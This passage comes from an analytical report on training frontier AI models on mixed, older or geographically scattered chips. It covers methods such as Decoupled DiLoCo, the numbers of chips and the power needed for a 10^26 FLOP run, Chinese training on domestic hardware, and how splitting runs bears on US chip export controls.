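Using only one kind of chip for each group of layers avoids much of the communication problem, because chips that hold the same layers can combine gradients through their maker's own library. Only the small messages between pipeline stages cross from one kind of chip to another.

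Tang and colleagues order the stages so that the chips with the most memory come first, because the first stage starts work on several microbatches before any gradients come back and has to store intermediate results for all of them. If a stage still runs out of memory, its chips can discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds arithmetic.

Layers take up memory as well as computing time, so this approach works best when faster chips also have more memory. A B200 has about 2.3 times the 16-bit speed of an H100 and 2.25 times the memory, so the two could divide the layers by speed and still use similar shares of their memory. An H100 is more than three times as fast as an A100 but has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. In a run with equal numbers of H100s and A100s, the H100s would need about 96 of the 126 layers to balance the computing time, and they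 might not have enough memory to hold them.

*ETH* (2026) measured this effect on a 13-billion-parameter model as the ratio of the slowest chips' computing time to the fastest chips', where 1 is perfect balance. When the software balanced layers, the ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.87 as memory and speed became more mismatched. At 1.87, the fastest chips would be idle for almost half of each step. The ratio stayed between 1.09 and 1.17 when the software ran several pipelines and gave them different amounts of data.

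Tang and colleagues preferred to vary the layers because very large models often leave room for only one sequence per microbatch, which limits how much a developer can adjust through data alone. This limit matters less when the total batch is large, because a pipeline can still process more or fewer microbatches per step. Adjusting only the data also requires each pipeline to hold the whole model, and some groups of chips are too small for that.

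Finding a good arrangement is hard because there are so many to search. A model with 40 layers can be cut into eight consecutive stages in more than 15 million ways, even before the developer decides which chips to use for each stage. Tao and colleagues calculated that adding a second kind of GPU to a 512-GPU cluster multiplies the number of possible plans by about 10¹³. Planning programs that account for differences between chips therefore tend to leave out other useful techniques, such as recomputing intermediate results. Even on mixed clusters, one of these programs, Metis, produced plans up to two times slower than those from a program that ignored the differences.

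Tao and colleagues' system, Tangram, first sorts the GPUs into uniform groups. It then uses an existing planner for uniform clusters to determine how each group should run a slice of the model, and joins the slices into a balanced pipeline. Models trained up to 2.3 times faster with its plans than with those of Metis and another planner for mixed clusters.

### How fast mixed clusters have run

To judge how much mixing chips slows training, Tang and colleagues compared the mixed cluster's speed with the sum of the speeds that each kind of chip had reached in a uniform cluster. *HETHUB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for a cluster of 128 AMD chips and 640 chips from an unnamed maker.

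| System and chips | Model | Batch | Speed against the uniform total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETHUB, 768 chips of two kinds | 70 billion parameters | Not stated in tokens | 92% |
| H2, 768 chips of three kinds | 100 billion parameters | 6 million tokens | 109% |
| H2, the same 768 chips | 100 billion parameters | 2 million tokens | 90% |
| H2, 1,024 chips of four kinds | 100 billion parameters | 8 million tokens | 104% |
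| H2, the same 1,024 chips | 100 billion parameters | 2 million tokens | 77% |

The AMD chips in HETHUB were almost twice as fast as the others. Adding them to the 640 slower chips raised training speed by 28%, when a perfect combination would have raised it by 39%. Part of the shortfall may come from the link between the two kinds of chip, which was an eighth as fast as links between chips of the same kind. Xu and colleagues' headline efficiency of 97.49% is for a different mix of chips.

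H2's results exceeded 100% because the chips compensated for one another's weaknesses. In a uniform cluster, chip B ran short of memory and had to recompute intermediate results. Mixing the chips avoided this because chip A could take the early stages, which need the most memory. The uniform clusters were a fairly weak baseline for this model, and mixing would help less with chips that have both high speed and enough memory.

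The lower results come from keeping the batch at 2 million tokens while the cluster grew, which left each pipeline with fewer microbatches and more idle time. This would also slow a large uniform cluster, so the mix of chips probably accounts for only part of the 23% shortfall in the last row.

Both teams also tested dividing the layers evenly, regardless of the differences between chips. This made each step 26% longer in H2 and 23% longer in HETHUB. These tests measured speed, but neither team reports the quality of a model trained to completion on mixed chips.

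### Decoupled DiLoCo

All these methods try to make unequal chips finish at the same time. That works while their speeds are predictable, but a chip that slows down or fails can still hold up the rest. The original DiLoCo has the same problem, because a slow replica delays every exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026, removes the requirement to wait.

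The method divides the chips into independent groups called learners. Each learner has at least one full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. A central program, the syncer, combines their work. It runs on ordinary processors, because it needs far less computing power than the learners. Google split the model into 24 fragments and synchronised each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. For each fragment, the process works as follows:

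1. Every learner keeps training. After each inner step, it reports its step count to the syncer, along with the number of steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, have reported. Google usually set the quorum to one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. This extra time is the grace window.
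4. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that reported, gives each version a weight, combines them and applies DiLoCo's outer step.
5. It sends the updated fragment to all the learners. Each one replaces its own version and carries on training.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. Google allowed two training steps for each exchange, so the spare time is

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise).

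If a step takes five seconds, reaching the quorum takes two and synchronising takes three, there are five seconds to spare. The syncer can use most of that time to wait for slower learners, keeping a small safety margin. All the learners keep training while it waits.

Fast learners process more text between exchanges, so their changes should count for more. The syncer sets each learner's weight to

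weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps).

Suppose a fast learner has taken 24 steps of a million tokens each, and a slow one has taken 12 steps of the same size. The fast learner gets twice the weight. If the slow learner had instead taken 24 steps of half a million tokens each, it would still have processed 12 million tokens, but its weight would be a quarter of the fast learner's. The formula gives larger batches more weight because their gradients are less noisy.

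The number of participating learners can also distort the size of the update. Google found that the learners' outer gradients are almost perpendicular, so they partly cancel when averaged. With eight learners, a plain average is only about 35% as long as each individual gradient. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, then multiplies the results. With 16 learners, this clearly improved the model's scores.

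This design makes it easier to combine different chips because each learner can divide the model among its own chips to suit their memory, and learners do not need to exchange gradients directly with each other. In principle, that should also make it easier to combine chips from different makers, although Google tested only its own TPUs.

Two runs with the same settings can produce different models, because the result depends on which learners send their updates in time. Google's software records the order of events so that engineers looking for a fault can replay a run exactly.

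### The test on two TPU generations

Google tried the method on eight learners, four with TPU v5p chips and four with another generation. The other generation is v5e in the paper's text, but v6e in the caption of its results table and in Google's announcement of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

The team varied the number of chips in each learner to allow for the chips' different memory sizes. The slowest learners then ran 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation in speed. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens. The scores below are averages across seven text benchmarks and seven image benchmarks.

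| How the syncer waited | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| For one learner, with no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| For one learner, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Waiting for every learner wasted 16% of machine time. Not waiting at all kept the learners busy but produced a much worse model, because the syncer often combined a fragment from only one learner at a time. The grace window restored quality without leaving chips idle. The remaining differences between the first and last rows are about as large as those between minor variants of the method elsewhere in the paper, so they probably mean little.

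The first row's scores on all 14 benchmarks match those the paper gives for an eight-learner run without failures, so Google may have reused that run's scores as its baseline. The comparison would still be useful, since Douillard says the mixed chips matched runs on a single type of chip.

An 18% difference in speed is small compared with the gap between some chip generations. An operator can narrow a larger gap by putting more of the older chips in each learner. The test doesn't show how well the method would work if some learners ran at half speed and kept sending changes based on much older versions of the model.

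Google also simulated adding spare chips partway through a run, which it calls scavenging. Doubling the number of learners for half of the total computation cut the training time by 25%. Ordinary data parallelism took 2% longer with the extra chips than without them, because it had to stop and reorganise. A 25% saving is what would be expected if learners could join and leave without any overhead, so a real fleet would probably save somewhat less.

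### Failures and distant sites

The same independence helps when chips fail, because a failure stops only one learner. Google tested this by training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The test used thousands of real chips at most but simulated the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million. Each chip in the simulated cluster failed once a year on average, so there was a failure about every 26 seconds.

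Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners had a goodput of 88%, compared with 58% for data parallelism that drops failed chips and continues with the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo's average scores were 69.8 for text and 58.6 for images, almost the same as the 69.7 and 59.4 for data parallelism. The 27% goodput for data parallelism in Douillard's announcement is for a weaker version that cannot continue with fewer chips.

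Google's simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, which is high. The unplanned interruptions in Meta's Llama run imply about one failure per chip every 5.8 years. At Meta's rate, a cluster would need about 7 million chips to have as many failures as Google simulated. In a milder simulation, with 150,000 chips and the same yearly failure rate, goodput was 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 88% for data parallelism. At Meta's rate, a cluster of around 870,000 chips would have that many failures. Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage in the largest clusters of the near future is therefore probably closer to ten percentage points than thirty.

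Google compared the quality of the resulting models with that of models trained using ordinary data parallelism only up to 9 billion parameters, and found similar scores. For mixture-of-experts models, it tested up to 3.8 billion active parameters. These models are far smaller than frontier models, though comparisons of DiLoCo at different sizes suggest that the method would not work worse on larger models.

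The largest model Google describes has 12 billion parameters. Douillard reports that the company trained it across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. According to the paper, the run used eight learners, which ran at about the same speed as learners in a single data centre.

Arithmetic explains the large difference. If eight learners combine 16-bit gradients for 12 billion parameters in a ring, each has to send 336 gigabits per step, which takes more than a minute even at 5 gigabits per second. An average fragment in Decoupled DiLoCo is 8 gigabits and takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send in one direction, while the chips keep working.

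The comparison exaggerates the advantage over a well-planned synchronised run, because nobody had reserved enough network capacity for synchronised training. Google's paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". The 12-billion-parameter run is better evidence that a company can use spare chips in distant data centres without building new links between them. It does not test distance and mixed hardware together, since neither account says that it combined different chip generations.

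## What older chips cost in number, power and time

A developer could also run a large job entirely on older chips. Suppose the developer wants to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 days at 35% utilisation.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips together have to deliver

10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.16 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s.

Since only 35% of peak speed turns into useful work, the cluster needs a peak speed of about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Dividing this by the peak speed of one chip gives the number of chips needed.

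| Chip | Peak at 16 bits, trillion FLOP/s | Chips needed | Peak at 8 bits | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 106,000 | no support | 106,000 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 33,400 | 1,979 | 16,700 |
| NVIDIA GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | 13,200 | 5,000 | 6,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 600 | 55,000 | no support | 55,000 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 148 | 223,000 | 296 | 112,000 |

NVIDIA lists a speed of 360,000 trillion FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, or 5,000 trillion each. That figure assumes sparsity, a pattern of zeros that lets the chip skip half of the arithmetic. Large training runs rarely use sparsity, so the relevant speed is 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* also gives. The standard B200 is a little slower, at 2,250 trillion, and the run would take 14,700 of them.

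The figure for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, is less certain. It comes from the simulator in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which assigns 230,400 trillion FLOP/s to a system of 384 chips, or 600 trillion per chip. Other estimates put the speed at nearly 800 trillion per chip, in which case about 41,000 chips would be enough.

A calculation by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, provides a check on the H20's speed. It puts about 2,700 H20s at the US regulatory threshold for a supercomputer, which is 200,000 trillion FLOP/s in 32 bits. That is about 74 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or about 148 trillion in 16 bits, because these chips are twice as fast at that precision.

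The A100 is old, while the H20 is a newer chip that NVIDIA made slower so that it could sell it in China. The H20 does less than half as much arithmetic per second as an A100, but it reads memory faster than an H100, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. This probably explains why the Institute for Progress rates it 20% faster than an H100 at inference (running a finished model), where chips spend much of their time reading memory. The H20 is therefore poor for pretraining but good for the part of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its attempts.

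Using 8-bit numbers widens the gap between generations. In 16 bits, an A100 cluster needs 3.2 times as many chips as an H100 cluster and 8 times as many as a GB200 cluster. If the newer chips work in 8 bits while the A100 stays at 16, those ratios roughly double, to 6.3 and 16. NVIDIA lists an 8-bit mode for the A100, but only for integers, which cover too narrow a range of values for most training. The doubled ratios are upper limits, because developers keep some arithmetic in 16 or 32 bits to avoid rounding errors.

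### Power and energy

Using older chips raises total power less than it raises the number of chips, because each older chip draws less. The table's power figures are the number of chips needed at 16-bit precision multiplied by each chip's rated power, which is 400 watts for the A100 and H20, 700 for the H100 and 1,200 for the GB200.

| Chip | Power of the chips | Energy over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
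| GB200 | 16 MW | 38 GWh |
| H100 | 23 MW | 56 GWh |
| A100 | 42 MW | 102 GWh |
| H20 | 89 MW | 215 GWh |

The A100 cluster has eight times as many chips as the GB200 cluster but uses only 2.7 times as much energy. If the GB200s ran at their full 8-bit speed, the A100 cluster would use 5.3 times as much energy as the GB200 cluster.

Epoch AI puts the power needed for each H100 at 1,700 watts, including overheads such as cooling, which is 2.4 times the power of the chip alone. At the same ratio for every chip, the GB200 site would need 38 megawatts, the H100 site 57, the A100 site 103 and the H20 site 217. The largest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, so a big company could fit the A100 run on one campus.

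### What equal utilisation hides

A small A100 cluster may well exceed the 35% utilisation assumed here for every chip. Relative to its arithmetic speed, an A100 has about twice the memory bandwidth and twice the NVLink speed of an H100, so it spends less time waiting for data. However, a developer would find it harder to keep 106,000 A100s busy.

With 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could train a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, on about 17 trillion tokens. At ten bytes per parameter, the model and optimiser take up 10 terabytes, which would nearly fill the memory of 128 A100s or H100s. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs holds 13.4 terabytes, so a whole replica fits within one fast NVLink network. On A100s, a replica has to be split across 16 servers that communicate through the slower data-centre network.

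The next table assumes a batch of 2,048 text sequences, like Llama's, and one replica per 128 older chips or 72 GB200s. The last row uses the rate of unplanned interruptions per chip that Meta reported for its H100s.

| | A100 | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 830 | 260 | 180 |
| Sequences per replica in each step | 2.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Time between interruptions | 29 minutes | 91 minutes | 3.8 hours |

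Meta's replicas had 16 sequences each, enough to keep a 16-stage pipeline reasonably busy. With two or three sequences, the pipeline would be idle most of the time. To give each A100 replica 16 sequences, the developer would need to increase the batch from 34 million tokens on H100s to about 109 million, which may exceed the critical batch size. Splitting the model differently could reduce the problem but would put more traffic on the slower links.

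A larger cluster also loses more time to interruptions. If each interruption delayed training by ten minutes, the A100 run would lose 35% of its time, the H100 run 11% and the GB200 run 4%. The A100 developer would then need 4.3 times as many chips as the H100 developer to finish on schedule, instead of 3.2. Google's software now recovers from many failures in less than a minute, and at that speed the difference would be small. Meta's figures come from new H100s, and A100s that have been in use for years may fail at a different rate.

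Moving between NVIDIA generations takes little software work, because they share a programming platform, CUDA. Moving to Huawei's chips takes much more. VTC News quotes James Wang, a developer at a Shanghai research institute, who estimates that switching to Ascend chips would add at least 50% to his team's time and costs. The article also cites an engineer in Beijing who says that training an established open model on Ascend takes two or three people about an extra month. For a new design such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the engineer expected about ten people to need more than six extra months.

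*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the work involved in further training DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's 384-chip systems. The team looked for kernels (small programs that run on the chips) that were slowing training down, then combined or rewrote them. It also built an AI agent to optimise the more complex ones.

### When used chips are worth buying

Older chips can still be worth buying if they are cheap enough. Matching one H100 at 16-bit precision takes 3.2 A100s, which draw about 1,400 watts more than the H100, including overheads. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $3,900 over four years. Assuming an H100 costs $25,000, A100s would be the cheaper choice below about $6,700 each.

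This leaves out the cost of the building. In Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design, data centres cost $90 billion, or $9 per watt, so 1,400 extra watts add about $12,400 in construction costs. A company that has to build new space should therefore pay no more than about $2,700 for an A100, and even less if it plans to train in 8 bits. Networking and repairs would lower the limit further. An owner whose A100s are already in a working data centre has paid for both the chips and the building, so keeping them running makes much more sense than buying a used fleet.

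A weak new chip can be worse value than an old one. The H20 costs $10,000 to $12,000, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*. The 223,000 H20s needed for the example run would cost about $2.5 billion, roughly three times as much as the H100s at the price assumed above. A buyer would choose H20s for such a run only if better chips were unavailable.

### If the A100s are in several places

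The example so far assumes one site, or several with fast links. A developer whose A100s are spread across data centres with slow connections would have to synchronise them rarely, which can increase the compute needed. If it increased by the factor of 1.5 that Epoch AI derived for eight DiLoCo replicas, the run would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Finishing in 100 days would then require 159,000 A100s, whose chips would draw 64 megawatts and use 153 gigawatt-hours of energy. That is 4.8 times as many chips as a single-site run would need with H100s training in 16 bits, or 9.5 times as many if the H100s train in 8 bits. Alternatively, the developer could keep the original 106,000 A100s and train for 150 days.

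The penalty comes from the slow links, so scattered H100s would face it too. The penalty may be well below 1.5 for a model this large. A method like Decoupled DiLoCo would at least limit the time lost to failures in such a large cluster.

### Why the developer cannot simply wait longer

The number of chips a training run needs is inversely proportional to how long it lasts. A run spread over a year instead of 100 days needs about 27% as many chips.

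| Chip, in 16 bits | 100 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 106,000 | 29,000 |
| A100, with a compute penalty of 1.5 | 159,000 | 44,000 |
| H100 | 33,400 | 9,200 |
| GB200 | 13,200 | 3,600 |
| Ascend 910C | 55,000 | 15,000 |
| H20 | 223,000 | 61,000 |

The chips use the same total energy, but the A100s now draw less than 12 megawatts. On these figures, even a developer with a modest supply of old chips could eventually reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

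The drawback is that later runs can overtake a slow one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Suppose a developer's own capacity grows at that pace, but a run has to finish on the chips it started with. If the developer waits s months before starting, the compute finished after T months is

C = R × 2^(s/d) × (T − s),

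where R is the compute that today's chips can do in a month and d is the doubling time in months. Waiting provides faster hardware but leaves less time to use it. C is highest when the run lasts d ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times, which is ten months here.

With a two-year deadline, a developer who starts today completes 24 months' worth of computing at today's capacity, while one who waits 14 months has four times the capacity for the remaining ten months and completes 40 months' worth. With a one-year deadline, a developer who starts today completes only about 2% less computing than one who starts at the best time, so a year-long run is only slightly beyond the practical limit.

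The limit depends on what would improve while the developer waits. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, more slowly than computing capacity, so computing capacity per watt doubles about every 23 months. A developer that can buy new chips but cannot get more power can therefore continue for almost three years with little loss.

A company that can get only A100s has no better hardware to wait for, but committing to one design for a long run still puts it at a disadvantage, because training methods keep improving and it can adopt few of the new ones mid-run. Assuming better methods double the value of each FLOP every year, the best run length would be about 17 months. The largest site's capacity would also grow 3.3-fold during a year-long run, so the finished model would have to compete with models from much larger runs. Adding newer chips partway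 through would help, but the developer would then have to manage a mixed cluster.

### Models trained on weaker chips

Most public evidence concerns chips that are weaker than NVIDIA's best, rather than old chips. Several Chinese companies have trained large models on chips whose performance NVIDIA reduced to comply with US export rules, or on chips made in China. The table gives training compute estimated with the 6ND rule, where N counts only the parameters active for each token.

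| Model | Chips reported | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 NVIDIA H800s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 8,192 Huawei Ascend chips | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 50,000 Chinese chips, maker not named | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The largest of these runs used about a tenth of the compute in the 10²⁶ example. All the chip counts come from the developers.

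DeepSeek-V3 provides little evidence about training on slow chips, because it was trained on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The main difference is that NVIDIA cut the speed of the H800's NVLink connections by more than half. DeepSeek's technical report describes working around this by avoiding tensor parallelism and reserving part of each chip for communication. The reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining imply a utilisation of 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and utilisation was only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. This is a good reason to doubt that 8-bit training would halve the number of H100s needed in practice.

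The Institute for Progress agrees that DeepSeek trained V3 and its successor R1 mostly on H800s and H20s. It also thinks Tencent probably trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, an inference from Tencent's own reports, which are inconclusive.

Huawei reported in 2025 that its Ascend chips reached more than 50% utilisation while training Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters. It reported 30% for a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version, trained on about 6,000 chips. If both figures are right, it is fair to assume equal utilisation for Ascend chips. But Huawei sells these chips, so it has an interest in reporting high figures.

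In a 2025 paper on its Ling models, the largest of which has 290 billion parameters, Ant Group said that using lower-specification chips had cut the computing cost of pretraining by about 20%. It did not name the chips. The saving depends on what Ant paid for them, so it doesn't show that weaker chips need less electricity or fewer engineers.

### What Meituan has claimed for LongCat-2.0

The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion active for each token, and says it was pretrained on more than 35 trillion tokens without having to return to an earlier checkpoint. The company claimed to be the first to train and run a trillion-parameter model entirely on a 50,000-chip cluster of Chinese-made processors, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic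 chips*.

Huawei probably supplied the chips. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, notes that Meituan used Huawei's communication library. Some outlets name the Ascend 910C, but xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, traces this to guesses based on memory size and network speed. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* pointed out that outsiders could not download the model at first. Meituan has since published it, so anyone can test its quality, but the parameters do not reveal which chips trained the model.

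Meituan's figures are also hard to reconcile. It says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days", which means at least two million. Spreading 10²⁵ FLOP over two million chip-days gives 58 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about 10% of the speed assumed above for a 910C. But xyzlabs relays a claim that utilisation exceeded 30%. Meituan may have counted each of the two halves of a 910C as a separate accelerator, included test runs in the total or used slower chips.

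At the lower rate, the same 50,000 chips would take about 400 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. If Meituan's account is accurate, Chinese chips can support a stable run a tenth of that size, but there is much less evidence that they can do so efficiently. xyzlabs reports that Meituan cut its daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised utilisation 1.5-fold, which suggests that failures and low utilisation were serious problems at first. Meituan also doesn't say whether all 50,000 chips were in one place, so the run isn't evidence of training across sites.

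Alibaba said in November 2026 that it was training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself. DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to pretrain its next model with Huawei, although Shen says DeepSeek had used Chinese chips only to run its V4-pro model, not to train it. According to VTC News, an industry source told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers still normally train on NVIDIA chips. VTC News also cites a report that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on NVIDIA's advanced Blackwell chips.

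Chip supply also limits these efforts. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2025 that Huawei had enough stockpiled parts for about a million 910Cs, and the example run would use 55,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

### Desktop chips in large numbers

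In December 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* cited a report by The Information that ByteDance and other companies had found in early tests that they could pretrain small models on linked RTX Pro 5500s. NVIDIA unveiled the chip, which is made for professional desktop computers, in September 2026, and US rules allow its sale to China.

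The Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 has 84 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than an H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, but it probably reads that memory slowly. It performs much like Nvidia's earlier RTX 6000D, according to specifications described in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The RTX 6000D has only about 40% of an H100's memory bandwidth. Chinese companies have asked server makers to find ways to improve the RTX Pro 5500's performance.

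The published accounts of the tests give no model size, number of chips or training speed, so it is unclear from them how many RTX Pro 5500s a large run would need. Small models are much easier to train because they fit on a few chips and need little communication between servers. The tests probably involved few chips. The Indian Express reported in October that NVIDIA had told customers to expect the first samples in December and commercial deliveries from early 2027. At the time, buyers wanted the chip mainly for inference.

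Chinese companies have since ordered more than 10 million of the chips, while NVIDIA plans to make 6 million over the next one to two years. The Chinese government may also stop companies from buying them in bulk. NVIDIA had been developing a server rack for 256 chips, which would make large clusters easier to build, but it has put the project on hold while it waits for guidance from both governments.

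## Whether splitting runs weakens chip export controls

The RTX Pro 5500 can be exported to China because its specifications fall below the limits in US export controls. The Commerce Department has changed those limits several times since 2022 and has added limits on the number of chips sold and on renting them abroad. Splitting a training run weakens some of these limits but not others.

### What makes a chip restricted

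The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office. A chip needed a licence for China if it exceeded two limits at once. One was on processing performance:

processing performance = trillion operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 times 16, or about 15,800. The limit was 4,800. The H100 scores the same in 8 bits, because halving the bits doubles the speed.

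The other limit was on link speed, the total rate at which a chip can exchange data with other chips, not counting memory. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives it as 600 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for a chip above both limits, but a chip with slow enough links needed no licence, however fast it could compute. NVIDIA therefore made versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links for China, called the A800 and H800.

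The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the new rule replaced link speed with performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now requires a licence if it scores at least 4,800, regardless of link speed, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92.

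The density limit concerns pooling on a small scale. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each scored below 4,800. A chip the size of an H100 (814 square millimetres) with a score of 4,800 would have a density of 5.9, so the limit applies much the same standard to smaller chips.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed, both directions | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
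|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Free to sell | Free to sell |

The 2023 rule also had a lower tier, which starts at a score of 2,400 for a chip with the H20's density. The H20 scores just under that. It is slower than the chips NVIDIA previously sold to China, but has faster links.

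The 2022 rule separately restricted supplies for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer by its computing power within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 metres long, 15 wide and 4 high. This limited how much computing power a buyer could concentrate in one place.

### Limits on quantity and remote use

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences worldwide and capped the number of advanced chips that many countries could import. Days before the May compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The controls on China stayed in place.

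The government has tightened and then loosened its controls on individual chips. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA that even the H20 needed a licence, and in July it said it would grant those licences. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

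The January rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The buyer must also screen its own remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

Permission did not lead to large sales at first. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang put NVIDIA's share of the Chinese AI accelerator market at zero.

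The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It restricts supplies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

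### The argument from pooling

The argument that distributed training defeats these controls holds only if developers can combine weaker chips in one run, China has enough such chips, and the loss of efficiency is tolerable.

There is good evidence that developers can combine weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the gap between Huawei's 910C and NVIDIA's B200 at about threefold, which a buyer can make up with more chips and electricity. If Meituan's account is accurate, LongCat-2.0 trained stably on 50,000 Chinese chips. In tests on about a thousand chips, methods for combining different chip types also kept most of the speed of uniform clusters.

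The loss from distance also looks tolerable for a company with good fibre. NVIDIA lost about 4% of its training speed when it split a run over 1,000 kilometres, and synchronising at every step doesn't increase the compute needed. A developer with only slow links might need 1.25 to 1.5 times as much compute to train with eight replicas. That would be expensive, but a government that regards AI as strategic could accept it.

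The number of chips is the hard part. Splitting a run changes where the chips are without adding any:

useful computing power of a pooled run ≤ (sum of the sites' computing power) ÷ compute penalty

Pooling chips across sites can make a single training run larger than any one site allows, but the country's total stock of chips still limits the run's size. How much pooling helps depends on how large that stock is and how much of it one developer could use at once.

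### How many chips there are to pool

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, held 81,000 H100-equivalents and could supply its computers with 170 megawatts. The estimate was based on satellite images of the site's buildings and cooling equipment and on Huawei's disclosures.

| Date | Computing power at Horinger, H100-equivalents |
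|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 141,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate is indirect. It relies partly on blurred cooling fans and parked cars in images to judge whether a building is running, and it works out the number of chips from the power the building's cooling could support and from Huawei's sales. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka.

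This is already enough for a large run at a single site. Horinger could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP example in about 41 days at 35% utilisation, or about 177 days at the much lower rate per chip that Meituan's figures imply.

Horinger is small compared with the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Huawei reached that size two years later, when Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 14 times as much computing power.

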